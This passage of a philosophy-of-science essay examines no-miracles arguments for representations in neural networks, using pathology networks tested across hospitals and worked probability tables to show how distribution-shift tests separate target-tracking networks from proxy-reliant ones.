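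*Explaining AI's successes* concludes only that successful systems contain quasi-representations, which needn't be about anything. This weaker conclusion is more likely to be true than the original, which also requires the states to be about something. If there is a 75% chance that a network contains a state playing the right role, and an independent 60% chance that such a state would be about something, the original conclusion has a probability of 45% and the weaker one 75%. The weaker conclusion also suits selective realists, who believe only certain parts of successful theories.

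The change doesn't help with proxies. Take 1,000 systems that fit the last row of the table. About 16 track their targets, and 15 of those succeed. Of the other 984, about 285 succeed. If all 285 rely on proxies, then all 300 successful systems contain a quasi-representation of something useful, but only 5% contain one of the target. So the argument is almost certainly right if it concludes that a successful system represents something useful, and probably wrong if it concludes that the system represents the target. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a no-miracles argument, without probabilities, that activations in networks that generalise well correspond to entities in the world. The same ambiguity applies there, because activations that correspond to a proxy such as grass would satisfy the claim without corresponding to the target.

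Weather models show why a network might contain both kinds of state. In *Learning from Nature*, Lean, Alexe and colleagues (2025) at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts studied GraphDOP, a model trained only on weather observations. They report evidence that it represents the state of the Earth system in a form common to different types of observation, and that it also represents the characteristics of the observing systems. A model needs both to predict an instrument's readings. But a forecaster interested in the weather can't tell from the accuracy of those predictions alone how much of it comes from representing the instruments.

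### The dilemma about prediction

Pizzochero and Ratti challenge the notion of success. On their view, a correct answer is an accommodation to the extent that its input shares the patterns of the training data. In the ideal case, a held-out slide from the training hospital contains all of those patterns, so a correct answer about it is pure accommodation. A pure prediction would need an input with none of them, and a correct answer would then be luck.

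Defenders of the no-miracles argument can therefore define success in two ways. If success means novel prediction in the strict sense, almost no network succeeds, however accurate, and the first premise is false. If success means correct answers about unseen inputs, ordinary held-out slides aren't enough, because the network may have learned the hospital's stain. Slides from another hospital are better evidence, but Pizzochero and Ratti say that correct answers about them are still mostly accommodations, so selection explains them.

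The strict reading defeats the argument, but it is too demanding. Even a network that tracked metastases perfectly could never predict one in this sense, because the appearance of metastatic tissue is a pattern from its training. General relativity would seem to fail this standard too, since its most famous prediction, that the Sun bends starlight, involves the same gravity as the planetary orbits astronomers already knew.

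Pizzochero and Ratti anticipate this comparison and answer that Einstein also relied on principles that didn't come from the data his theory had to fit, such as the equivalence principle, which says roughly that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable within a small region. Networks, they argue, have only generic constraints, so nearly everything they get right comes from patterns in their training data. The difference is real but a matter of degree, since experiments showing that different materials fall at the same rate supported the equivalence principle, and AlphaFold 2's designers built in geometrical rules instead of leaving it to learn them.

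A reply to the first horn can be reconstructed from Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel's premises. They assume that correct answers about items in the training set don't count as success, so a novel prediction need only concern something outside that set. They also want to explain why a system succeeds in its present state, whatever produced that state. Neither premise requires an input that shares no patterns with the training data.

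The same premises suggest a reply to the second horn. At Radboud, selection favours any rule that works there, whether it depends on metastases or on Radboud's shade of purple, so selection alone can't explain why the network also works at Canisius. Pizzochero and Ratti add that training selected the network on patterns that the two hospitals share. But that is a claim about what the network has captured, and they regard quasi-representations as close to such patterns. Their explanation therefore contains much of what Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel want to conclude. The network succeeds at Canisius because it has captured the shared patterns, and its training history explains how it came to do so.

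Calling a success an accommodation doesn't determine the value of $k$ in the formula. Selection makes $k$ high on the original hospital's slides, where local proxies work, but not on slides from a hospital where those proxies fail. Pizzochero and Ratti accept that success after a shift should raise our confidence that a network has captured its target. They also reject the view that only predictions can strongly confirm a model. Since they allow these successes to count as strong evidence, they need a further reason to say that the realist can't use them.

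Their best reply, again reconstructed from what they say, starts from the fact that they take no position on whether patterns shared by two data sets reflect causes. Success at Canisius then supports the claim that the network uses something common to both hospitals, which might be crowded cells. This is correct, and it limits what one shift test can establish, but it doesn't show that success under better-chosen shifts would be equally weak evidence.

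### How shift tests change the sum

A shift test helps to the extent that networks that track their targets pass it more often than networks that rely on proxies. Suppose that a quarter of 1,200 networks track their targets, as in the first illustration, and that 90% of the tracking networks and 60% of the others pass a first test. A second, independent test is harder, and only 80% of the tracking networks and 10% of the others pass it.

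| | Track the target | Rely on a proxy | Share that track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 300 | 900 | 25% |
| Passed the first test | 270 | 540 | 33% |
| Passed both tests | 216 | 54 | 80% |

Passing the first test is only weak evidence that a network tracks the target, because most networks that rely on proxies also pass it. Passing the second is much stronger evidence, even though that test wrongly fails more of the networks that do track the target. Before relying on a pass, a buyer should therefore ask how many networks that use a known proxy would also have passed. For many proxies, developers can find out by training networks to use the proxy and then testing them.

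The 80% assumes that the two tests are independent, meaning that passing the first makes a network of either kind no more likely to pass the second. Suppose instead that the second test alone would still pass 80% of the original networks that track and 10% of those that don't, but that every network passing it had also passed the first. Then 240 networks that track and 90 that don't would survive, and the share that track would be 73%. The drop is small because the second test separates the two kinds of network much better than the first.

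Repeating the weak test and counting each pass as fresh evidence is much worse. If the 540 networks rely on crowded cells, they will pass at every further hospital, and so will the 270 that track metastases. Someone who treated ten such tests as independent would calculate a 95% chance of tracking, but the true share would still be 33%.

Tests of the same system are seldom independent. Different hospitals may use the same scanners and stains, and their labels can share errors because pathologists who learned the same criteria tend to make the same mistakes. Developers may also have chosen their networks for doing well on all the public shift tests. As Pizzochero and Ratti note, the training data of many popular models aren't public, so a user may not know whether a new hospital's slides are new to the network.

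Looking inside the network doesn't guarantee independent evidence either, because a probe fitted and checked on the agency's own photographs can succeed by relying on the same proxy as the network's answers.

The most useful second test is one that networks relying on the remaining proxies should fail. For the 270 tracking networks and 540 others that passed at the second hospital, that could be a set of crowded healthy tissue and sparse metastases. If 90% of the tracking networks and only 5% of the others passed it, 243 and 27 would remain, and nine in ten of those would track their target.
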